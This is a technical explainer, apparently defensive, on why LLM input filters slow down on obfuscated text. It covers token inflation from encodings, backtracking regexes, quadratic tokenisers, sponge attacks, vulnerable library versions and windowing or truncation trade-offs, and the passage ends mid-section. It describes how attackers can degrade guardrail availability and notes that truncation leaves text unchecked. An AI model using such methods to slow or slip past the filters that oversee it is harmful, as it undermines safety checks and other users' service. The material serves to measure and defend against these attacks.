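# Guardrail latency under attack: why input filters slow down on obfuscated text, and how to measure and limit it

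## What an input filter is and where its time goes

An input filter checks text before it reaches a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text. Operators use input filters to catch requests for harmful content, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training (jailbreaks), and instructions that a third party has hidden in a document or web page (prompt injection). "Guardrails" is a broader term that also covers checks on the model's output.

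An input filter can take much longer to check one text than another of the same length. Obfuscated text, for example, has been altered with odd spacing, look-alike characters or an encoding to make its meaning harder to detect, so a filter may have to do extra work to recover that meaning. An attacker who can slow the filter also slows the service behind it, even if the filter classifies every text correctly.

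### Why the request waits

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, describe the usual layout of a chatbot. The user's message passes through a prompt filter on its way to the main model, and the answer passes through a response filter on its way back. Each filter runs its own model, and the steps follow one another, so the times add up:

$$L = T_{\text{pf}} + T_{\text{llm}} + T_{\text{rf}} + 2T_{\text{net}}$$

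Here $T_{\text{pf}}$, $T_{\text{llm}}$ and $T_{\text{rf}}$ are the response times of the prompt filter, the main model and the response filter. The last term is the network time to reach the two filters when they run as external services, and it grows with the size of the message.

The request waits for the filter's verdict because a verdict that arrives after the model has acted cannot prevent the action. A chatbot operator can instead start the filter and the main model together and hold back the answer until the verdict arrives. The user then waits for the slower of the two, and the operator pays for some answers that users never see.

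Agents leave less room for this. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output (for instance by calling a function the model selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Some of those function calls send an email or run code, and can't be undone. The results may also contain text from strangers, so a careful operator filters them as well as the user's first message. A task with twenty such steps needs twenty checks, which take five seconds in total at a quarter of a second each.

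Khatri and colleagues avoid most of the wait by training a small classifier, called a "probe", on the main model's internal activations and running it while that model works. Their probes took under 1 millisecond (ms), compared with 50 to 500 ms for typical generation. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have, and they tested theirs only on LLaMA-3.1-8B. They say most production systems use separate guard models.

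### Three kinds of filter

The fastest filters are rules and patterns. They check text against lists of forbidden strings or regular expressions that describe the shape of a suspicious passage. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses regular expressions as the first stage of a filter that runs on the operator's own machines. This stage looks for encoded passages and signs of two known attack families, and it adds less than 0.1 ms per request.

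The second kind is a classifier, a machine-learning model that outputs a score. In Reflex-Guard, a compact model of about 33 million parameters turns the text into a vector of 384 numbers, and a small classifier turns the vector into a probability that the text is harmful. The filter blocks the text if the probability reaches a threshold (0.25 by default). Filtering takes 37.6 ms in total, most of it spent producing the vector.

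A generative guard model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, such as "safe" or "unsafe", perhaps with a category of harm. Ahmed and colleagues give a latency of 255 ms for Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, and about 250 to 900 ms for the broader group of language-model judges and cloud moderation services. For the cloud services, this includes 100 to 300 ms of network time. Some generative guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, and they take longer the more they write.

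Ahmed and colleagues built one of the systems in this comparison, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but the orders of magnitude are plausible. Khatri and colleagues quote measurements by Albrethsen and colleagues that range from 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for different guard models, a term that covers both classifiers and generative models. Both the classifier and Llama Guard 2 fall well inside that range. Roughly, a pattern check takes a fraction of a millisecond, a small classifier takes tens of milliseconds, and a generative guard takes hundreds.

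### The latency sum

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens before the model runs. A generative model then works in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens together. In decode, it produces output tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it, until it produces a token that marks the end. A classifier has a reading phase much like prefill but no decode phase, because it produces its score in that single pass.

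The time that a filter takes is therefore a sum of five terms:

**total time = cleaning + tokenising + reading the input + writing the verdict + waiting in the queue**

Cleaning covers whatever the filter does to the raw text first, such as normalising characters or decoding an encoded passage. A pattern filter may do little else. The content of the input can change some terms more than others.

| Term | What sets it | Does the content matter? |
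|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Length of the text, and how much of it needs normalising or decoding | Yes |
| Tokenising | Length of the text, and the tokeniser's algorithm | Usually a little |
| Reading the input (prefill) | Number of tokens | Yes: equal numbers of characters can give unequal numbers of tokens |
| Writing the verdict (decode) | Number of tokens written | Yes for a generative guard; the term is zero for a classifier |
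| Waiting in the queue | Requests already ahead | Only through the content of the other requests |

The reading term varies with the text, because the embedding model (the model that produces the vector) has to process every token up to its length limit. Ahmed and colleagues call the time for their embedding stage constant, but they mean that it stays the same whichever classifier comes after it.

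Suppose a generative guard reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 50, which are invented but reasonable speeds. A 400-token message then takes 40 ms to read, and a five-token verdict takes 100 ms to write. If the guard first writes 300 tokens of reasoning, writing takes a little over six seconds and the other terms hardly matter. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, their survey of the field, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that the compute needed for generation rises in proportion to the number of output steps, and that the model's own output, which an attacker can steer, determines that number.

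Unlike the other terms, the queue term depends on more than one input. Gu and colleagues count guardrails among the resources that requests share, so a slow check on one request can also delay other users.

Users experience added latency, which is how much longer the same request takes with the filter on than with it off. If the filter runs before the main model, the added latency is the filter's total time plus any network time. If the two run in parallel, it is only how much later the filter finishes than the model.

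### Averages and percentiles

An average can hide the slow requests that matter here, so engineers measure tail latency with percentiles. The p95 is the response time that 95% of requests do not exceed, and the p99 is the time that 99% do not exceed. Suppose that out of 1,000 checks, 980 take 40 ms and 20 take two seconds. The mean is about 79 ms, which matches neither group. The median and the p95 are both 40 ms, and only the p99, at two seconds, shows how long the slow checks take.

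Rare slow checks can affect many agent tasks because each task involves many checks. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a slow check, a twenty-step task has about a one in three chance of at least one.

Even a p99 describes only measured traffic. An attacker can choose inputs that ordinary traffic may never contain, and the slowest of those can take far longer than the p99 of a normal week. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or established exhaustively. Most studies search for slow inputs, so they can't rule out slower ones.

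### Wrong verdicts and late verdicts

A filter can fail by giving the wrong answer, which security researchers call an integrity failure, or by not answering in time, which they call an availability failure. Most work on attacking filters concerns integrity. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the adversary wants. They define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the service. Both definitions require intent, but a filter can also miss its deadline because a customer has pasted in a harmless document that is hard to process, which delays the people waiting behind it just as an attack would.

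Latency attacks are inputs meant to make a system do an unusual amount of work, whether or not its answer changes. NIST's taxonomy lists "energy-latency" attacks as availability violations against predictive AI, the branch that covers classifiers. According to the taxonomy, the attacker needs only the ability to send queries. The index for generative AI has no such entry, but the accompanying diagram shows "increased computation" as a form of availability attack, and the text describes injected prompts that make a model do a time-consuming task before it answers. A generative guard model does a classifier's job, so it makes sense to consult both branches for a risk register.

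The two failures call for different monitoring. Gu and colleagues point out that a latency attack may leave the prediction unchanged, often by design, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy may miss it. An operator who scores a filter every week on a labelled test set but never checks its timings could see perfect scores despite a serious availability problem. A late verdict can also have the same effect as a wrong one if the operator lets requests through when the check has not finished.

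*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is an entry in the list of ten risks for LLM applications kept by OWASP, a software-security non-profit. The risk arises when an application allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", which can lead to denial of service, financial loss, degraded service and model theft. A slow filter fits best under "resource-intensive queries", unusually demanding inputs that prolong processing. It may also belong under "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of a provider who pays for computing by use. The entry mentions input filtering only in connection with side-channel attacks, which extract information about a model, so a team following it could easily protect the main model and forget the filter in front of it. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August, and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*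 reports that unbounded consumption is sixth in it and prompt injection is still first.

### Sponge examples

The idea of attacking a neural network through its running time dates from about 2020. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts by observing that a network can use very different amounts of time and energy on inputs of the same size. It calls inputs that exploit this difference sponge examples because they soak up energy. The difference has two causes. Some hardware saves work by skipping zeros inside the network, and some algorithms make a variable number of passes for inputs of equal size. The second cause is more relevant to text filters because, as Gu and colleagues note, common graphics processors generally do not skip arbitrary zeros automatically.

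Shumailov and colleagues found language models much more vulnerable than vision models, with latency and energy frequently rising by a factor of 30. Another abstract of the same paper gives a rise in energy of 10 to 200 times across both kinds of model, so 30 is better read as a typical figure than as a limit. In their best-known result, a 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft Azure's translator from 1 ms to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000.

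Such a factor, called an amplification, is the time an adversarial input takes divided by the time a comparable benign one takes, so it depends heavily on the benign time. If the benign response took 100 ms, the same six seconds would be an amplification of 60. The experiments also assumed a target without rate limits, and they are now more than five years old. They showed that the gap exists and that an outsider can find it by timing responses, but not how large it is for today's guard models.

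The paper presents its attack as the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system, to its authors' knowledge. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) largely agrees. It credits the earlier paper with bringing availability into a field that had studied only integrity and confidentiality, though its table lists two other attacks from the same year as that paper that also increase computation. Most of the later attacks in the table target vision models, and none targets a guard model.

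Flooding, the older way to take a service down, exhausts its network capacity with requests. Gu and colleagues distinguish latency attacks from flooding because they exhaust the model's computation instead, and because their leverage comes from the work that one request causes. The closest equivalent they name in conventional software is an input that makes a badly written regular expression search for a very long time. Suppose a filter handles one check at a time, at 40 ms each, and receives an input with an amplification of 30. That input occupies the filter for 1.2 seconds, as long as thirty ordinary requests would, but a rate limiter counts it as one request.

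## Cleaning, decoding and tokenising obfuscated text

Before a guard model runs, ordinary code on the processor prepares the text. A thorough filter normalises the characters, removes invisible ones, decodes any encoded passages, compares the result with its patterns and then tokenises it. These steps are usually quick, but whether they stay quick depends on how the work grows with the length of the text. A text a hundred times longer takes a hundred times as long if the growth is linear, but ten thousand times as long if it is quadratic.

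### Normalising and removing characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows the same character to be written in several ways. *reducing ttft by cpumaxxing tokenization*, a blog post by the cloud company Crusoe, gives the example of "é", which can be a single character or an "e" followed by a combining accent. Normalisation converts both to one form, so that the patterns and the tokeniser treat them alike. Some forms of normalisation also turn stylised letters into plain ones, but none replaces a Cyrillic letter with the Latin letter it resembles, so a filter needs a separate lookup table for look-alikes.

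All of this should take linear time, because the code can pass over the text once and look up each character. Python's standard normalisation function did not always do so. *Potential DoS via quadratic complexity in unicodedata.normalize()* (Ulbrych, June 2026) reported that the function could take excessive processor time on certain inputs, whichever form of normalisation the caller asked for. The flaw, CVE-2026-3276, affects versions of CPython, the standard implementation of Python, before 3.15.0b2, according to stack.watch's *Python unicodedata.normalize() DOS via Long Combining Runs* (2026).

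Red Hat's *CVE-2026-3276* rates the flaw as moderate and warns that it could disrupt applications that run the function on untrusted text. Input filters do this, so an operator who added normalisation to catch obfuscated text may also have added the flaw. Red Hat offers no workaround, so patching is the remaining option. AWS's *CVE-2026-3276* (2026) lists fixed packages from July 2026 for Python 3.11 to 3.13 on Amazon Linux 2023, and shows fixes for the older Amazon Linux 2 as still pending.

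Removing invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, takes one more pass. If the code copies the whole text each time it deletes a character, the time grows with the number of deletions multiplied by the text's length, which is quadratic when there are many deletions. Writing the kept characters into a new string avoids this. Deleting an invisible character can also join a letter and an accent that it had separated, so a robust filter normalises the text again afterwards. This adds little time if normalisation is linear.

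Repeated copying is an easy mistake to make. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, contained a form of it in the code that prepares image and audio inputs. OSV's *CVE-2025-46560* says this code took quadratic time because it joined lists inefficiently, in versions from 0.8.0 up to but not including 0.8.5.

### Decoding and scanning again

To check what an encoded passage means, a filter has to decode it and scan the result. If the result contains another encoded passage, the filter has to decode and scan again.

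The cost of this repetition depends on whether decoding makes the text shorter. Base64, a common encoding, uses four characters to represent three bytes. Each decoded layer is therefore at most about three-quarters as long as the layer around it. For a text of $n$ characters, the total length that the filter scans, over any number of layers, stays below

$$n\left(1+\tfrac{3}{4}+\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2+\cdots\right)=4n$$

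So if the scan is linear, nested Base64 can increase the work by a factor of four at most.

That bound no longer holds if the filter also decompresses data, because a decompressed passage can be hundreds of times longer than the original. It also fails if the filter can't tell which encoding it has found and tries several. With three decoders, each applied to every result of the previous round, four rounds could produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 extra texts to scan. Real traffic should stay far below this, because most wrong guesses fail at once or produce noise that the filter can discard. Worst-case estimates should still use the full count, and this growth is why filters need a limit on decoding depth.

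Decoding also gives the guard model more text to process if the filter keeps the original text beside the decoded version.

### Why some patterns take so long

Many regular-expression engines work by backtracking. When a pattern allows several ways to match, the engine picks one and continues. If the rest of the pattern fails to match, the engine goes back to the last choice and tries another.

*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) counts the steps an engine takes to match a simple pattern: any text, any text again, an equals sign, then any text. The first two parts can divide the characters before the equals sign between them in many ways, and the engine may have to try them all. Matching a three-character string with the equals sign in the middle takes 23 steps, while matching a 22-character string with the equals sign near the start takes 555.

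A 20-character string with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps, over seven times as many as the slightly longer one. The engine tries every way of dividing the characters, fails, and starts again from each later position. This matters for filters because most of the text they check is harmless and matches nothing. Patterns with one repetition inside another can be much worse, because the number of ways to divide the text can double with each extra character, reaching a billion at 30 characters.

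Linear-time engines avoid this by following all the possibilities at once. Graham-Cumming traces the method to a 1968 paper by Ken Thompson. The engine keeps a list of every position in the pattern it could have reached, and updates the list as it reads each character. The list holds each position only once, even if several routes lead to it, so it can never be longer than the pattern. The example pattern has five positions, so the engine updates at most five entries for each new character, whatever came before it.

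The time is then proportional to the length of the text multiplied by the size of the pattern, whatever the text contains. These engines leave out some features, such as backreferences, which match a repeat of an earlier part of the text, so an operator who switches engines may have to rewrite a few rules. The short times that Ahmed and colleagues report for Reflex-Guard's pattern stage describe only the inputs they tested. A guarantee for other inputs has to come from the engine or a careful review of each pattern.

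### Cloudflare's outage of July 2019

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites. Its web application firewall closely resembles an LLM input filter, because it checks incoming web requests against rules and blocks those that look like attacks.

At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer deployed a small change to the rules that detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages. One new rule contained a regular expression that backtracked heavily. Within seconds the rule had reached machines around the world, and processor use on those serving web traffic rose to nearly 100%. Visitors to sites behind Cloudflare got error pages, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the network had lost 80% of its traffic.

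The first alert came three minutes after the deployment. Staff suspected a new kind of attack and didn't identify the firewall as the cause until 14:00. The outage had also locked them out of their own control panel, which delayed turning the firewall off. They disabled it worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the deployment. Customers went without that firewall until 14:52, although Cloudflare's other protections kept running.

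Cloudflare had deployed the new rule in a "simulate" mode, which records what a rule would have done without blocking anything. The firewall still has to run a rule to record its result, so simulation uses as much processor time as enforcement. Anyone who tries out a new LLM filter in a log-only mode takes the same risk if the filter runs on the same machines as the live service.

Graham-Cumming lists eleven contributing causes, several of which could occur in any filter. The regular-expression engine had no guaranteed limit on its running time. A few weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a protection against excessive processor use in a rewrite meant to reduce processor use. The test suite sent the firewall a huge collection of requests to check that it blocked attacks and let ordinary traffic through, but did not check for runaway processor use. The new rule hadn't increased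 the suite's running time either, so timing the tests would not have revealed the fault.

Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the missing protection and inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules by hand. It also planned to add performance profiling to the tests, release rules in stages, and switch to either the RE2 or Rust regex engine, both of which have guaranteed running times.

### How byte-pair encoding works

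Text that passes the patterns then goes to the tokeniser. Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs, following a fixed list of merges in order of priority.

GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* works through the string "abacbb", with a vocabulary that contains a, b, c, ac, bb, ab and acbb, in that order of priority:

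| Step | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Start | a, b, a, c, b, b |
| Merge a and c | a, b, ac, b, b |
| Merge b and b | a, b, ac, bb |
| Merge a and b | ab, ac, bb |
| Merge ac and bb | ab, acbb |

The tokeniser merges "ac" before "ab", even though "ab" comes first in the string, because "ac" has higher priority. A later character can therefore change how earlier ones combine, which makes BPE awkward to compute quickly.

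The simplest implementation checks every neighbouring pair, merges the one with the highest priority, and repeats. A string of $N$ characters has $N-1$ pairs to check in the first round and can need up to $N-1$ merges, so the total work grows with $N^2$ (guillaume-be, *Byte Pair Encoding and Data Structures*, 2021). In the example, the rounds check 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 pairs, or 15 in all.

For this reason, tokenisers usually split the text into words or similar pieces first and apply BPE to each piece. A thousand six-letter words need at most 15,000 pair checks, while an unbroken string of the same 6,000 letters could need about 18 million. As long as the pieces stay short, the work grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically.

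The pieces are not always short. A pasted DNA sequence may be one run of thousands of letters. Pieces can also be long in languages that don't put spaces between words. Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, found that the usual rules leave longer pieces in Chinese than in English. When they replaced the merging code in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser library, with a faster algorithm, speed on Chinese text rose by 35% to 59%, depending on the vocabulary. On English text it stayed the same or fell slightly.

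A filter can't solve this by cutting a long piece at an arbitrary point. According to the documentation of GitHub's tokeniser library (docs.rs, *bpe 0.2.1*), such a cut generally changes the resulting tokens, and finding a safe place to cut normally requires tokenising the text first. After an arbitrary cut, a guard model would receive tokens that differ from the ones its own tokeniser produces.

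Some tokenisers, such as CodeLlama's, have no splitting step. Jiang and Gong measured the effect on speed with Hugging Face's tokeniser library, which many open models use. The library processed English articles at 2.59 MiB (roughly 2.7 million bytes) per second when it received them one at a time, but at only 0.80 MiB per second when all 3,722 were joined into one text of about 16.5 million bytes.

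The splitting step can also be slow, because it usually uses a regular expression. When Jiang and Gong profiled tiktoken on program code, with their own faster merging code installed, splitting took about 80% of the processor time and merging about 6%. They also found that splitting can fail outright. With OpenAI's o200k vocabulary, long inputs caused errors in the regular expression before merging began. l0rinc (2024), in *Add possessive quantifiers to avoid catastrophic backtracking*, had already fixed one crash of this kind in tiktoken by changing the splitting patterns so that the engine could not backtrack. The errors Jiang and Gong saw suggest that the fix did not cover every case. A different library, described in docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.8.1*, splits most text with hand-written code and uses a linear-time engine for the rest.

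### Linear, heap-based and quadratic tokenisers

GitHub wrote its own tokeniser because its coding assistant, Copilot, has to count tokens in very large numbers of source files from strangers. Its engineers worried that some of those files, "intentionally or not", could take pathologically long and threaten the service. They compared three ways of doing the merges:

- **Quadratic:** tiktoken searches through the pairs again after every merge.
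- **Heap-based:** Hugging Face's library keeps the candidate pairs in a sorted structure (a heap), so it can find the next merge without a full search. The time grows with $n \log n$, slightly faster than the length.
- **Linear:** GitHub's library works from left to right. At each position it finds the one token that can validly come last, and it needs only the tokens it has already found to do so.

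On random text that the splitting step could break up, GitHub's library was almost four times as fast as tiktoken and about ten times as fast as Hugging Face's, on a single processor thread of an Apple M1 laptop. On text that the step could not break up, the running times of all three grew as expected, with tiktoken's growing quadratically. The library's documentation reports tests on pieces of length 10 to 10,000, taken from a random text of 20,000 tokens. Over that thousandfold range, linear growth multiplies the time by a thousand and quadratic growth by a million.

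The fourfold lead on ordinary text has little to do with merging. The documentation puts the lead at about three times and attributes it mainly to a faster regular-expression engine in the splitting step. Jiang and Gong's results support this. They tested each merging method in tiktoken without changing the splitting, using their English articles and the o200k vocabulary. Tiktoken's original code took 1.77 seconds, GitHub's fastest method 1.78 and their own 1.74. An operator with ordinary English traffic would see no benefit from changing the merging code, and a benchmark on that traffic would not reveal the quadratic worst case.

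Jiang and Gong also question how linear GitHub's method is, because its running time is proportional to the length of the text only for a fixed vocabulary. In the worst case, the time also grows with the square of the longest token's length. The running time of their own algorithm grows only with the square of that length's logarithm. To show the difference, they built a vocabulary with merges nested 4,096 deep and a matching input of about 2 MiB. Their algorithm took 37 ms, while GitHub's two left-to-right methods took 15.3 and 23.9 seconds, at least 400 times as long.

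The gap is real, but an attacker can choose only the text, not the vocabulary, and no ordinary model has a vocabulary like this one. In the tokenisers that Jiang and Gong tested, the 99th-percentile token length is between 12 and 21. For a deployed filter, the important difference is between tiktoken's quadratic method and either of the faster ones.

Jiang and Gong note that BERT, a model family behind many small text classifiers, uses WordPiece rather than BPE, so these timings apply mainly to guards built on newer language models.

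### Faults in language-model libraries

Several security advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe slow patterns in libraries that a guard model may depend on. Two concern Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models. *CVE-2025-6638* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a slow regular expression in MarianTokenizer, a tokeniser for translation models, and rates its severity 7.5 out of 10. *CVE-2025-6051 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes another in EnglishNormalizer, which standardises English text. Version 4.53.0 of Transformers fixes both.

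vLLM has had more of them. The AI vulnerability database AVID records a pattern with nested repetitions in the code that parses tool calls (CVE-2025-48887). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51171 · Vllm · Vllm* (2026) adds several more, including one in the part of vLLM that accepts chat requests. Version 0.9.0 fixes these.

Two later flaws concern patterns that users supply. vLLM lets a user send a regular expression that the model's output must follow. Debian's *CVE-2026-55574* reports that vLLM compiled these expressions with no time limit, so a single request could hang a worker process indefinitely. Version 0.24.0 fixed this, but OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* describes a "missed sibling" in another part of vLLM, which was not fixed until version 0.26.0. An operator who runs a guard model on vLLM can avoid both flaws by not letting outside users set this option.

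None of these advisories describes an attack on a guard model, and an English-language filter would probably never load a translation tokeniser. The flaws in the serving software matter more, because a guard model running on vLLM uses the same serving code as any other model there.

### How large these costs are beside a model call

For ordinary text, the work done before the model runs adds little to the total time. In a benchmark in docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.1*, published by the developer of a competing tokeniser, OpenAI's tiktoken took 32 microseconds for 900 bytes and 1.5 ms for 45 kilobytes. Hugging Face's library is slower. At the speed that Jiang and Gong measured for Llama 3.1's tokeniser on separate English articles, 45 kilobytes would take about 16 ms. A guard model that reads 10,000 tokens a second would need more than a second for the same text, which is roughly 11,000 tokens.

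On a bad input, tokenising can take longer than running the guard model. A quadratic tokeniser may need up to 50 million pair checks for an unbroken string of 10,000 characters, and up to 5 billion for one of 100,000. At an assumed billion checks a second, the shorter string takes up to 50 ms, about as long as a small classifier. The longer one takes up to five seconds, more than three times as long as the slowest guard model in the range that Khatri and colleagues quote.

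Willison (2024), in *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*, passed on a warning from the developer Tom MacWright about inputs of 100,000 characters. He advised cutting the text to a maximum number of characters before giving it to tiktoken, even if only to count the tokens. A token limit comes too late, because the filter has to tokenise the text to check it.

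## Why more tokens mean a slower classifier

A classifier's running time increases with the number of tokens in a text, and altered or encoded text usually produces more tokens per character than ordinary prose. Such a message can therefore take several times as much computation to check as ordinary prose of the same length.

### Why altered text splits into more tokens

A BPE tokeniser gets its merges from a large collection of training text. A string that occurs often in that collection, such as a common word, gets its own token. The tokeniser represents a rare string with several shorter tokens, in the worst case single bytes. Odd spacing, look-alike characters and encodings turn common strings into rare ones.

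*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage from a speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the original into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, the passage is still 613 characters long but becomes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. A classifier would have 2.3 times as many tokens to process. Some encodings also add characters, which multiplies the increase in tokens per character.

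To test how generally encoding reduces the number of characters per token, Zychlinski and Kainan applied five kinds of encoding to about 20,000 English prompts and measured the ratio with four widely used tokenisers. A threshold of 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, separated the original prompts from the encoded ones with at least 99.1% accuracy for every encoding. They propose using this ratio as a filter because it takes almost no extra computation once the tokeniser has run. An operator could also use it to predict how long a text will take to check.

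But a low ratio is weak evidence of an attack. The method became much less accurate on languages such as Chinese and Arabic, and Zychlinski and Kainan had to add a second tokeniser to recognise those scripts. Program code and tables also use more tokens than prose of the same length.

### Honest users who pay the same penalty

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared token counts for the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. With the tokeniser that GPT-4 used at the time, Italian needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as English, Arabic three times and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15 times. With the tokeniser of RoBERTa, an older model that many classifiers build on, Shan needed 18.8 times as many. GPT-4's tokeniser split one Shan word for "you", written as a consonant with three diacritics, into nine tokens, compared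 with one for the English word.

The gap has narrowed since then but has not closed. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens in professional translations of the same news articles. French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens as English, depending on which of seven current tokenisers he used. On the six tokenisers he tested with all 124 translations, the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many as English. Khmer needed 2.4 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser and 14.3 times as many with Mistral's, the lowest and highest figures for that language. The French translation has 18% more characters than the English text, which explains part of its higher token count.

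An operator can reduce the penalty by choosing a guard model whose tokeniser suits its users' languages. Petrov and colleagues found that Bulgarian needed 5.5 times as many tokens as English with RoBERTa's tokeniser, but only 1.16 times as many with that of XLM-R, its multilingual relative. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenisers, includes measures for comparing such penalties between languages.

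A token count from one guard model doesn't apply to another. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that, for 100 random sequences of tokens from DeBERTa, the model family behind many small classifiers, Llama Guard's tokeniser produced about 1.73 times as many tokens. Because the sequences were random, the ratio may not hold for ordinary text, but an operator who runs two guard models should count tokens separately for each.

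### The arithmetic of one layer

Most guard models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Inside a layer, each token is a list of $d$ numbers, and $d$ is called the model's width. Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference*, set out the sizes of the matrices that a layer multiplies. If each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation, the work for $n$ tokens has three parts:

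- **Projections:** the layer multiplies each token's numbers by four matrices of size $d \times d$. This takes $8d^2$ operations per token, or $8nd^2$ in all.
- **Attention:** the layer compares every token with every other token, then combines their numbers according to the results. Each of these two steps takes $2n^2d$ operations, so together they take $4n^2d$.
- **Feed-forward step:** the layer multiplies each token's numbers by two more matrices, which usually expand them to a width of $4d$ and shrink them back. This takes $16nd^2$ operations.

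The total is

$$24nd^2 + 4n^2d$$

The fuller formula in *Scale or Reason?* (2025) includes a small extra term for turning the comparison scores into weights.

If the number of tokens doubles, the first term doubles but the second quadruples. Take a model of width 768, the width of the widely used BERT-Base, and a message that grows from 500 to 2,000 tokens because of obfuscation:

| Operations per layer | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | Increase |
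|---|---|---|---|
| $24nd^2$ | 7.1 billion | 28.3 billion | 4 times |
| $4n^2d$ | 0.8 billion | 12.3 billion | 16 times |
| Total | 7.8 billion | 40.6 billion | 5.2 times |

The number of layers doesn't affect the increase, because every layer does the same work.

More generally, multiplying the number of tokens by $k$ multiplies the arithmetic by

$$k \cdot \frac{6d + kn}{6d + n}$$

This is close to $k$ for short texts and approaches $k^2$ for very long ones. The linear and quadratic terms are equal when $n = 6d$, which is 4,608 tokens at a width of 768. Wider models stay close to linear on longer texts. At a width of 4,096, which is typical of a guard model with eight billion parameters, the same growth from 500 to 2,000 tokens multiplies the arithmetic by only 4.2.

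### Fixed windows

Many classifiers accept only a fixed number of tokens at a time, called the window. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, lists the windows of 14 models. Ten have a window of 512 tokens, one has 1,024 and three have 2,048.

A 2,000-character message fits into one 512-token window if each token covers four characters, but it needs four windows if each token covers only one. A filter can check these windows one by one and keep the highest score, so a single suspicious window is enough to block the message.

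Splitting the text this way makes the cost linear. With windows of $w$ tokens, there are $n/w$ windows, and the total work per layer is

$$\frac{n}{w}\left(24wd^2 + 4w^2d\right) = n\left(24d^2 + 4wd\right)$$

The bracket on the right contains only constants, so four times as many tokens now take four times the work instead of 5.2 times. The work is reduced because the model no longer computes attention between tokens in different windows.

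For the same reason, the model may miss an attack that spans two windows. Overlapping the windows helps, but the model then has to process more tokens. Sheltron, one of the 14 detectors, uses 1,024-token windows that start 768 tokens apart, so on a long text it processes about a third more tokens than it would without the overlap.

### Scanning or truncating

The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* gives timings for two classifiers that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, both with a 512-token window. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the larger model takes 92.4 ms to check 512 tokens, and the smaller one, with 22 million parameters, takes 19.3 ms.

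These timings let us compare three ways of handling the inflated 2,000-token message with the larger model. A full window takes 92 ms, about as long as the original 500-token message would take.

| Method | Time until the verdict | GPU time used | Text checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows in sequence | 370 ms | 370 ms | All |
| Windows in parallel, on four idle GPUs | 92 ms | 370 ms | All |
| Truncation to one window | 92 ms | 92 ms | About the first quarter |

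Meta recommends splitting long inputs and scanning the segments in parallel. This keeps the verdict fast as long as there are idle GPUs, but an inflated message still uses four times as much GPU time, which is then unavailable to other requests.

*JavelinGuard* (2025), which describes a family of small security classifiers, instead relies on the models being fast enough to check several segments in sequence. This is reasonable for a small model such as Prompt Guard's 22-million-parameter version, which would need about 77 ms for four windows, less than the larger version needs for one. But the smaller version caught fewer of the attacks in Meta's private benchmark, 88.7% compared with 97.5% for the larger one, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless English prompts.

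Meta also modified the tokeniser to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. This was meant to stop attackers from evading the classifier, but it might also limit token inflation. The card gives no token counts to show whether it does.

Truncation is the only one of the three methods that limits both the time and the computation, but it leaves the rest of the text unchecked. It is also common. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ten of the 14 detectors truncated long inputs, while the other four, Sheltron and three versions of Prompt Guard, scanned them in windows.

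Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured how much truncation reduces accuracy. They tested Laya, an openly available classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. By default its window holds 512 tokens, but the question and answer options share that space, which left 444 to 485 tokens for the text in their tests. Laya cuts any excess from the end of the text.

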